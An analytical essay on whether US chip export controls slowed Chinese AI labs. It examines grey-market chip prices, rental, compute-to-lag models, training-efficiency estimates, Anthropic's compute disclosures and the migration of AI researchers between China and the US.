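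Low H200 imports therefore don't show that Chinese companies didn't want the chips or couldn't afford them, because their own government impeded the purchases. If the orders for the 600,000 chips were firm, they suggest that the companies had the money, since the chips would have cost $15 billion even at the H100's price of $25,000 each.

Analysts in Washington mostly expected the H200 to help Chinese labs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) said it would ease their compute shortage in the short term. IFP calculated that with the H200 and similar chips, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money, and expected the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost. These forecasts assumed that Beijing would let the chips in.

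### Prices, queues and unspent budgets

Prices on the grey market are the most direct sign of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. Buyers would have little reason to pay these prices, without a warranty, if they could get the chips normally. Demand for grey-market chips also seemed to fall when the US lifted its restrictions on the H20.

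Some of the premium on smuggled chips covers the smugglers' costs and risks, so it doesn't measure how badly buyers want chips. It also doesn't show how many more chips China would buy at normal prices. For example, a lab that pays double for a thousand chips may be unable to afford a hundred thousand at the list price.

Unspent budgets are better evidence on that point, because a company that can't spend the money it set aside for chips is short of supply, while one that spends everything and looks for more is short of money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be below its earlier forecast because of the availability of AI chips. DeepSeek is an example of a company short of money, since Liang reportedly told investors that even 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model of the largest size.

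Waiting times are the weakest of the tests in practice. American companies also wait for Nvidia's chips, so a wait in China shows an effect of the controls only if it is longer than the wait in America, and no public dataset compares the two. Huawei's small allotment to DeepSeek is the clearest sign of rationing. It suggests that production, and not only money, limits how many domestic chips Chinese labs can get.

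The tests probably disagree because they concern different companies. The buyers of the H20 and the company that couldn't spend its budget were big firms with large profits from advertising, games and shopping. Chip supply seems to have limited them more than money did. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have no such profits and have to raise what they spend, so money may well limit them before chip supply does.

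### Why didn't they rent more?

The best argument that a shortage of capital held Chinese companies back comes from the rental market. Until November 2026, they could legally rent the latest Nvidia chips abroad at ordinary prices. OpenAI and Anthropic also own hardly any chips, so if export controls had been the only constraint, Chinese companies could have rented as much compute as American labs did. They rented only the equivalent of about a million H100s.

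Chinese companies may have had reasons besides a lack of money for not using more computing power abroad. Good chips were scarce everywhere, and American labs had signed large contracts early. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, and Chinese companies had to worry that Washington would restrict their use of foreign sites, as it eventually did. Chinese data rules also made it awkward to serve Chinese users from abroad. These reasons weaken the argument that money was the constraint, but they don't refute it. ByteDance evidently managed to arrange a very large cluster abroad, so companies with enough money and good enough customers could do so.

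### What would the same money have bought?

The prices also allow a rough estimate of how much compute the controls cost China even if they had no effect on spending. Suppose Chinese companies had spent the same amounts, but on Nvidia chips at normal prices. The figures below are in millions of H100e and start from ChinaTalk's count:

| Source | Actual | Same money without controls |
|---|---|---|
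| H20s | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Other legal imports | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Domestic chips | 0.90 | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Rented chips | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.1 to 6.0 |

The first row divides the $18 billion spent on H20s by $25,000, the price of an H100. The row for smuggled chips removes a premium of 1.5 to 2 times. The estimate for domestic chips is the most uncertain. Epoch assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip is priced at about $20,000. At that price, a dollar spent on an H100 buys 1.6 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the Huawei chip, and a dollar spent on a B300 buys 3.4 times as much.

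On these assumptions, China would have about 1.4 to 2.1 times as much compute for the same money, and a gap of 8 to 1 would shrink to between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. The estimate is crude because it ignores the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth and assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips and that Beijing would have let companies give up Huawei's chips. But it suggests that higher prices and worse chips explain a substantial part of the gap, and that lower spending explains a larger part.

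That larger part isn't all a shortage of capital, because scarce chips can also deter investors. An investor in an AI lab is mostly paying for compute. If the lab can't get chips, or has to pay double for them, the same investment buys less progress and can be expected to bring in less revenue, so the investor may put in less money or none. The lab's accounts would then show a shortage of funds, though the original cause was a shortage of chips.

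There are signs of this in late 2026. According to Nanos and colleagues, banks have paused loans for Southeast Asian data centre projects with Chinese tenants. The banks had been willing to finance these projects until the chips became a legal risk. The effect is harder to see for labs inside China, and part of their funding shortage is unrelated to chips. Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI than American ones, as Yao said in January, so investors would probably have expected lower revenue even without export controls.

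## How much capability does a compute gap cost?

The leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, and their models are four to eight months ahead. To work out how much of that lag comes from the compute gap, we need a rule for converting a ratio of compute into months. There are at least two ways to build one. Starting from the speed of research gives a lag that grows by about eight months a year, while starting from the size of training runs gives a steady lag of roughly five to eleven months.

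### What labs use compute for

An AI lab uses compute to train the models it plans to release, to test better training methods, and to serve users. If a chip shortage leaves less compute for training, the lab has to make its next model smaller or train it on less data. If there is less for experiments, the lab finds improvements more slowly, which holds back every later model. Having less compute to serve users mainly reduces its revenue.

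The final training run can be a small part of a company's total computing. According to CSIS, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. If the company had about 50,000 chips of that generation, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the run was equivalent to using all of them for only a few days.

National totals also include a lot of compute that frontier labs don't use. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Outsiders know even less about how Chinese labs divide their compute, apart from remarks like Lin's that serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's.

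### From research speed to months

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the ratio because research doesn't divide neatly among more machines. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If research speed rises with some power $\alpha$ of compute, Parrack's two numbers determine the power:

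$$3.5^{\alpha} = 1.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51$$

Speed therefore rises with roughly the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, American labs would do research about 3.2 times as fast. In a year, Chinese labs would make the progress that American labs make in 3.8 months, so the lag would grow by 8.2 months. For any compute ratio $R$,

$$\text{growth of the lag, in months per year} = 12\,\big(1 - R^{-\alpha}\big)$$

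*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an exponent similar to Parrack's. Its formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, and comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research). With an exponent of 0.45, a tenfold compute gap adds 7.7 months to the lag each year. The agreement is weak evidence at best, because Parrack offers only a rough figure and Greenblatt's exponents are a modelling choice.

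A fixed exponent also assumes that compute and talent have an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ of exactly 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes the same assumption about compute and scientists. Whitfill and Wu got one estimate well above 1 and another close to zero. Here is what each value implies if both countries have equally good researchers and the two inputs have equal weights:

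| How compute and talent combine | Yearly growth of the lag, 3.5-fold gap | Yearly growth of the lag, tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 4.8 months | 6.5 months |
| In between (σ = 1) | 5.6 months | 8.2 months |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 8.6 months | 10.8 months |

Even if talent is a good substitute for chips, the lag should grow by about five months a year or more.

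The exponent is probably rising, because labs now use chips to run AI systems that do research as well as to run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If compute supplied all the labour, the two exponents in Greenblatt's formula would add up to 1, and a lab with a tenth of the compute would do research at a tenth of the speed. A lead in capability would also speed up research. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI takes over more of the research tasks that previously only humans could do.

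### The lag has not grown like that

The best Chinese model of September 2024 on Epoch AI's index, Qwen2.5-72B, came out three months after the first American model with a higher score. If the lag had then grown by 8.2 months a year, it would have reached 18 months by July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A model that far behind would have scored about 143, like OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and was 4.4 months behind.

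Release-day lags vary widely, from one month for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to nearly seven for Kimi K2 Thinking that November, so the measured growth in the lag depends on the starting model. The lag grew by 0.8 months a year between Qwen2.5-72B and Kimi K3, and by 2.2 months a year between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. Both rates are far below 8.2, and below every number in the table.

Perhaps the American compute advantage was smaller in the past. Estimates rose from fivefold in April 2025 to tenfold in December 2026, though they measured different things. But even with a fivefold advantage, the lag would have grown by 6.6 months a year. For it to grow by only 2.2 months a year, the advantage would have to be just 1.5-fold, which no estimate supports, or the exponent would have to be below 0.1 with a tenfold advantage. Compute would then hardly matter for research, and it would be strange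 that American labs use so much compute for research.

The rule has two flaws that explain part of the difference. Parrack's figure is for labs of equal capability, but Chinese labs are behind. A lab six months behind is looking for improvements that American labs found six months ago, when they had fewer chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. If research compute grows as fast, American labs had about half as much six months ago, so the relevant ratio is 5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and the lag grows by 6.6 months a year. The lag would grow more slowly as it got longer, and would stop growing at about 20 months, when Chinese labs would have as much compute as American labs had at the same stage.

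The other flaw is that research is only one source of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. Training runs can grow by the same percentage in both countries even if one has a tenth of the chips, so slow research would hold back only part of Chinese progress. With both corrections, the lag should grow by about four to five months a year.

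That is still more than the one or two months in Epoch's scores. Chinese labs must be getting the equivalent of roughly two to four and a half months of American progress a year from somewhere else. The corrections are crude, so this is only a rough estimate of what is left to explain.

This could well be because following is easier than leading. Chinese labs read the same published research as everyone else, and they can see which ideas worked. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Chinese labs can also train on American models' answers or steal secrets. Parrack warns that such copying could wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight.

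Copying also explains why the lag would be steady. The further behind a lab is, the more it has to copy, so its lag settles near the time that copying takes, even if its own research is only a third as fast as that of American labs. A steady lag is therefore poor evidence that compute doesn't matter. More compute might let Chinese labs copy faster or make new discoveries.

### If everyone knows the same methods

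Now suppose that Chinese labs learn every American improvement immediately, and that only the size of their training runs holds them back. As Epoch AI explains, better software lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. Multiplying training compute by this efficiency gives effective compute. If American effective compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, a lab with $R$ times less training compute trails by

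$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

This lag stays the same for as long as the ratio does.

How fast does efficiency improve? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and ran the regression

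$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ has a separate value for each of three periods and captures progress that all developers share. The term $\nu_j$ is the effect specific to each developer, the "secret sauce" of the title, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

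Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% correct to about 69%. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, about 3.5-fold a year. After allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models from the same developer at the 10th.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated faster improvement, with the compute needed for a given capability score falling by a factor of about six each year. Ho and colleagues developed the statistical method behind the ECI and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about compute, so they could then compare the scores with training compute to estimate the rate.

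Here is what these estimates imply if American training runs also grow 4.1-fold a year:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag from a 3.5-fold gap | Lag from a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by CSIS | 3-fold | 6.0 months | 11.0 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 5.7 months | 10.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.7 months | 8.6 months |

A 3.5-to-1 gap in training compute would produce almost exactly the lag that analysts observe. This match doesn't show that the compute gap causes the lag, because nobody knows the true ratio and Chinese labs surely don't learn every American method immediately.

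The rule also gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. According to the estimate from purchases and prices, Chinese companies could have bought 1.4 to 2.1 times as much compute with the same money without the controls. If they had enlarged their training runs in proportion, they would be between one and three and a half months closer to the American frontier. This covers only the effect of higher prices and worse chips, so the slowdown is larger if the controls also discouraged investment.

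### How much of the frontier is scale?

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute, and conclude that developers without access to large amounts of it will probably fall behind. If that is right, chip controls target the most important input.

The result depends heavily on a few closed models. In the paper's data, the training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so the paper's formula (six times parameters times tokens) gives $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That implies about $4 \times 10^{27}$ for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published the real number. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of that, compute grew only 500-fold, and its contribution to the improvement was about a quarter smaller.

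GPT-4.5 is also an odd choice of frontier model, because it scores five points below o1 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier. The paper's frontier therefore probably leaves out the reasoning models that have led the field since.

### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Outsiders seem to overestimate training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, added that many of the models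 took far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

An H100 can do nearly $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is typical for training, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to do $10^{26}$ operations. Those chips would be about 1% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute. A large Chinese company could train a model with that much compute, so being unable to buy more chips isn't what stops it. DeepSeek may be unable to afford a model as large as the world's largest, as Liang reportedly said, but that doesn't explain why it trails models that took much less compute than the largest.

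The disclosure covers only one company and "most" of its models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more compute. He had guessed that the company trained its Opus 4 models with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and has since lowered his estimate. He also suspects that one of the later Opus models learned partly from Mythos. If so, that model's own training run is a poor guide to what a competitor would need, because it also relied on compute spent on Mythos.

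Overestimating a model's training compute would seriously distort attributions based on it. Researchers usually count the part of a capability gain that training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. If a Claude model took a third of the compute that outsiders assumed, its training was three times as efficient as they thought, and some of the credit that such studies give to American chips belongs to American methods. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, so the disclosure doesn't contradict them directly, but it is a reason not to apply their 80% to 90% to the models of 2026.

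Training also now has more than one stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Using Kaplan's data, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. The formula that Mertens and colleagues used includes only pretraining, so it would miss such gains or count them as efficiency gains.

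Chip controls may still matter, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

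Tadepalli disagrees about the 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, because untested ideas are worth little. He calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI explains less than half of the acceleration and research compute explains much of the rest. He infers the extra chips from the company's incentives and hasn't observed them. METR's range for the acceleration was also wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But nobody in this dispute thinks larger training runs were the main cause.

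If the same is true of the US and China, the chip controls slow Chinese labs mainly by limiting experiments. That effect is much harder to measure than the size of a training run, because labs publish almost nothing about experiments that fail.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

The Brookings argument that controls may speed up Chinese AI relies on the claim that labs that can't buy more chips learn to do more with the ones they have. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of the model's design changes are ideal for chips that exchange data slowly. The H800 is such a chip, so at least some of those changes were a response to American controls.

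The gains were real, and researchers elsewhere reproduced some of them. Whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient overall is less clear. CSIS considers the low cost of V3 a continuation of an existing trend, and some American companies had already found the same methods and kept quiet. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. For Microsoft, which has no shortage of chips, the factor was 60. (This probably flatters Microsoft. Developers of small models tend to do well in the regression, and it counts learning from another model's answers as efficiency.)

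Anthropic is another counterexample. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Companies often believe this about themselves, but Anthropic's report that it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs supports the claim. A lab with many chips can run experiments to find out how to train models with fewer.

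If Chinese labs would have had 1.4 to 2.1 times as much compute without the controls, the square-root rule implies that their research would have been about 1.2 to 1.45 times as fast. Scarcity would have to make their researchers 20% to 45% more productive to cancel this loss. A gain that large is conceivable, but nobody has measured the effect.

Even if scarcity did produce new methods, American labs can use them too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued after DeepSeek's success that when training gets cheaper, companies spend more on it to build smarter models. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a method that doubles efficiency adds as many points for a lab with a tenth of the chips as it does for its larger rival, so the gap is as wide as before once both have the method. DeepSeek published its methods, so it had them to itself for a short time at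 most. Methods for coping with slow connections between chips are an exception, because labs with fast connections don't need them, but they only make up for a handicap.

Some methods, such as the transformer, bring larger gains to labs with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help large training runs most. They therefore think past algorithmic progress favoured developers with more compute.

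In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a new design that might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. If the saving grows smoothly in between, each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 1.3 times as large. A tenfold gap in training compute would then have the effect of a thirteenfold gap, which adds about a month to the lag at Ho and colleagues' rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing unless a lab has the training compute to exploit them. In that case, a Chinese lab short of chips could make a discovery that improved its American rivals' models but not its own.

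Kaplan's figures weaken this reply somewhat. If a training run of $10^{26}$ operations is enough for a model near the frontier, the larger Chinese companies can reach the scale at which such methods become useful, though they would still have far fewer chips for testing new ideas.

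## Do talent and organisation explain what compute does not?

ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, is projected to have about 350,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, and DeepSeek about 35,000. If ByteDance's training runs were also ten times as large and both companies knew the same methods, ByteDance should be roughly nine to eleven months ahead. That is longer than China's lag behind the US, so ByteDance should be comfortably ahead of other Chinese developers.

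ByteDance has not kept a lead over other Chinese developers in language models. In March 2026 its Dola-Seed-2.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in Arena's user votes, but DeepSeek's newest model was then three months old. By the last week of November, the leading Chinese models on Arena's overall list were Moonshot's Kimi K3 (in 22nd place), Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). None was from ByteDance or DeepSeek. Moonshot is a start-up and almost certainly has far less compute than ByteDance.

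ByteDance does better in images and video. In the same week, its Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image list as the highest Chinese model, and two weeks earlier its Seedance models ranked sixth and seventh in video. ByteDance and DeepSeek are partly making different things. Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026) reports that on 31 July DeepSeek released a version of V4-Flash with better agent skills and ByteDance released a new video model. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, while Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficiency and getting AI into use.

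Timing and release policy also blur the comparison. Chips that ByteDance has in December can't have trained a model that people were voting on in November. ByteDance may also have better models that it hasn't released.

Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training at ByteDance, said in early December that a lab taking shortcuts to get results now may struggle to approach the upper limit of intelligence (王 (2026), *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*). The headline of ITBear科技资讯's *字节Seed管理层谈不蒸馏* (2026) makes clear that managers at ByteDance's Seed were defending their decision to bet on scale and not to distil other companies' models. According to Brookings, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other labs of large-scale distillation. If both accounts are right, some of what looks like DeepSeek's superior talent came from American models. But ByteDance has an interest in criticising shortcuts while its own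 language models aren't leading.

### Which labs get compared

The choice of labs is also biased. Suppose there are four labs, one for each combination of much or little compute and strong or weak talent, and that much compute and strong talent each add one point of capability. The labs with much compute average 1.5 points and the others 0.5, so compute is worth one point. But if the lab with neither strength is left out because nobody writes about it, the averages are 1.5 and 1, and compute seems to be worth only half a point. DeepSeek is famous because it did well with few chips, but plenty of Chinese labs with few chips did badly and don't appear in comparisons like this one.

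ByteDance's position shows that compute alone is not enough to produce the best model, but DeepSeek might still gain a lot from ten times as many chips.

The experience of Meta, an American company, also suggests that talent matters. Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they still trailed the leaders. That summer it hired a new team at great expense, and by mid-November 2026 its Muse Wonder was third on Arena's overall list, according to IT之家. This is about as close as the industry comes to an experiment that changes a company's people but not its chips. However, Meta also kept buying chips, and a single company's recovery could have other causes.

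SpaceX is a weaker example. It owns the largest AI data centre in the world and makes the Grok models, none of which were in Arena's top eight that week. But OpenAI, which was close to the lead on other indexes, had no model in the top eight either. Amazon and Microsoft are weaker examples still, because they buy many of their chips to rent to other companies.

### Who built DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek's papers list hundreds of authors, which makes its staff unusually easy to study. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) covers the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five major papers. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. They found career records for 271 of the 356, and 145 of those (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China, compared with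 55.2% a year earlier.

DeepSeek's team included 126 researchers who had studied or worked abroad at some point, and 80 researchers had an American affiliation. CSIS therefore went too far when it wrote in 2025 that the technical team appeared to have trained almost entirely in China. Foreign experience seems more common at the centre of the team, where only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China.

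Among the DeepSeek researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution takes this as evidence that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But someone who studies in the US and stays there is unlikely to write a DeepSeek paper. The sample consists mostly of people who chose a Chinese employer, so we can't use it to estimate how many others chose differently.

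The citation counts are a flawed measure of talent for a similar reason. The median for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because researchers across the field were citing DeepSeek's papers. Anyone who helped build a famous model will score highly on this measure, however talented they were beforehand.

Organisation is harder to measure, but DeepSeek's history suggests what it might contribute. Trading at High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund, depended on fast computing, and DeepSeek inherited engineers used to getting the most out of their hardware. People at leading American labs told CSIS that their labs also recruit from high-frequency trading for this reason. Keeping a team together may also matter. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed within a year, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), while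 DeepSeek's group of regular authors stayed the same size. The comparison is loose, because Seed is a much larger team and DeepSeek's papers sometimes credit people who have already left.

### More stay, but few return

Articles such as Liu's *The returnees* (2026) describe a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. To find out how common this is, one has to start with researchers who were in the US and see where they went.

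*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed for the long term, so the study shows no clear rise in departures.

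One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. A head count weights everyone equally, but his return probably did more for Chinese AI than most of the others put together. Even a small flow of people can therefore matter a great deal, depending on who is in it.

The larger change is that fewer researchers leave China in the first place. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and compared them with a smaller sample from 2022. Here are its results, with Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019:

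| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of these, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| All authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |

Almost everyone who works in China also took a first degree there, so multiplying the first two rows nearly gives the third. China's gain between 2022 and 2025 can therefore be split between those two factors. Under the Shapley value, which averages over the two possible orders of changing them, the growth in Chinese graduates accounts for about 7 percentage points and their greater tendency to stay for about 6. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from China educating more researchers, regardless of where they prefer to work.

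The US still attracts far more people than it loses. For every American-trained researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the US, down from 46 in 2022. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants but has had trouble recruiting foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

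These percentages are less precise than the sample size suggests. The Carnegie Endowment found that 57% of authors had started in China, but *The Economist* put the figure at 51% for the same conference, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic publish little at conferences, so the people who build the strongest models are mostly missing from the sample. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but part of that change may only reflect American companies becoming more secretive.

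Still, these numbers make it hard to conclude that China lacks good AI researchers. If talent explains part of the lag, the shortage is probably of people who have already trained a frontier model, or of managers who let researchers try risky ideas, as Yao argued. Counts of conference authors don't measure either of these shortages.

### Do researchers follow the chips?

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that Chinese researchers go to the US for higher salaries, much more compute and talented colleagues. Liang reportedly attributes the whole difference in talent to compute. If researchers mainly go where they can run experiments, some of the lag that looks like a talent gap is an effect of the chip controls.

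If access to chips influences where researchers work, departures from China should rise after the US tightens its chip controls, especially from the labs that lose the most compute, and fall after it loosens them. It would count against this claim if researchers moved to places with fewer chips, or if pay, visas and family explained their moves instead.

The table offers a rough test of whether access to chips affects where researchers work. Papers for NeurIPS 2022 were submitted that May, five months before the first chip controls. The share of Chinese-trained researchers working in China rose by 20 percentage points in the three years before the controls and by another 12 in the three years after. If access to chips decided where most researchers work, the share should have fallen. The rise slowed, as it would if the controls had a modest effect. But the 2019 figure includes students, travel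 reopened after the pandemic, and a share that has already reached 57% has less room to grow. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that access to chips affects where researchers work, and the continued rise is fairly good evidence that it does not decide where most of them work.

Individual careers give mixed evidence. Yang went home to start Moonshot in 2023, months after the first controls. A researcher who had studied at MIT joined Zhipu and said on a podcast that he had come back for his wife, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article. Guo Yichen, a founder who splits his time between Singapore and Beijing, says that Chinese investors value his American degrees more than Silicon Valley would. He also says that some of his peers gave up on their start-ups and joined large companies for a steady salary and plenty of compute.

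The departures from ByteDance are a better test than any one career, because the company has so many chips that a shortage is an unlikely reason for leaving. About 30 of the people who left Seed went to Tencent, and one of them now leads Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text. Tencent also has a lot of compute, so these moves don't show researchers giving up chips. To know whether Seed is losing talent overall, we would also need to count the people who joined it.

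Pay is an obvious alternative to compute as an explanation. The best-paid specialists in China now get up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, and Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). American offers can be much larger. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These are extreme cases, and the typical difference is surely smaller. The effects of pay and compute are hard to separate because the companies that can afford the highest salaries usually have the most chips.

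A better study would compare NeurIPS authors who need chips to train large models with those who prove theorems and don't need them. If compute drives migration, the model trainers should have become more likely than the theorists to leave China after 2022, and visa rules or a general boom in Chinese AI couldn't easily explain the difference. NeurIPS authors list their career histories on the conference's submission site, so some of the data already exist.

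The other half of Liang's argument is that researchers at a lab with few chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. Migration figures can't show whether this is true, because it could happen even if every researcher stayed in the country. A test would need to follow researchers with similar records who joined labs with different amounts of compute, and compare the quality of their later work.

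### Policies that move people

The US has almost no policies aimed specifically at AI researchers. In 2022 it banned people from helping Chinese chip plants, but it has no similar general ban on helping Chinese labs train models. The rules that do affect AI researchers have other purposes. A 2020 presidential order bars from the US Chinese graduate students and researchers in any technical field who have ties to institutions that support China's military. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, which would apply to many professions and nationalities.

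If anything, these rules probably help Chinese labs. The Carnegie Endowment names tighter visa restrictions and the growing number of AI jobs in China as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home. The restrictions also keep some researchers out of American labs. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has therefore called for the repeal of the 2020 order.

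If talent explained two months of the lag, those months would count towards the slowdown only if the chip controls had caused the talent shortage, and the evidence for that is thin. Visa restrictions may even have shortened the lag.

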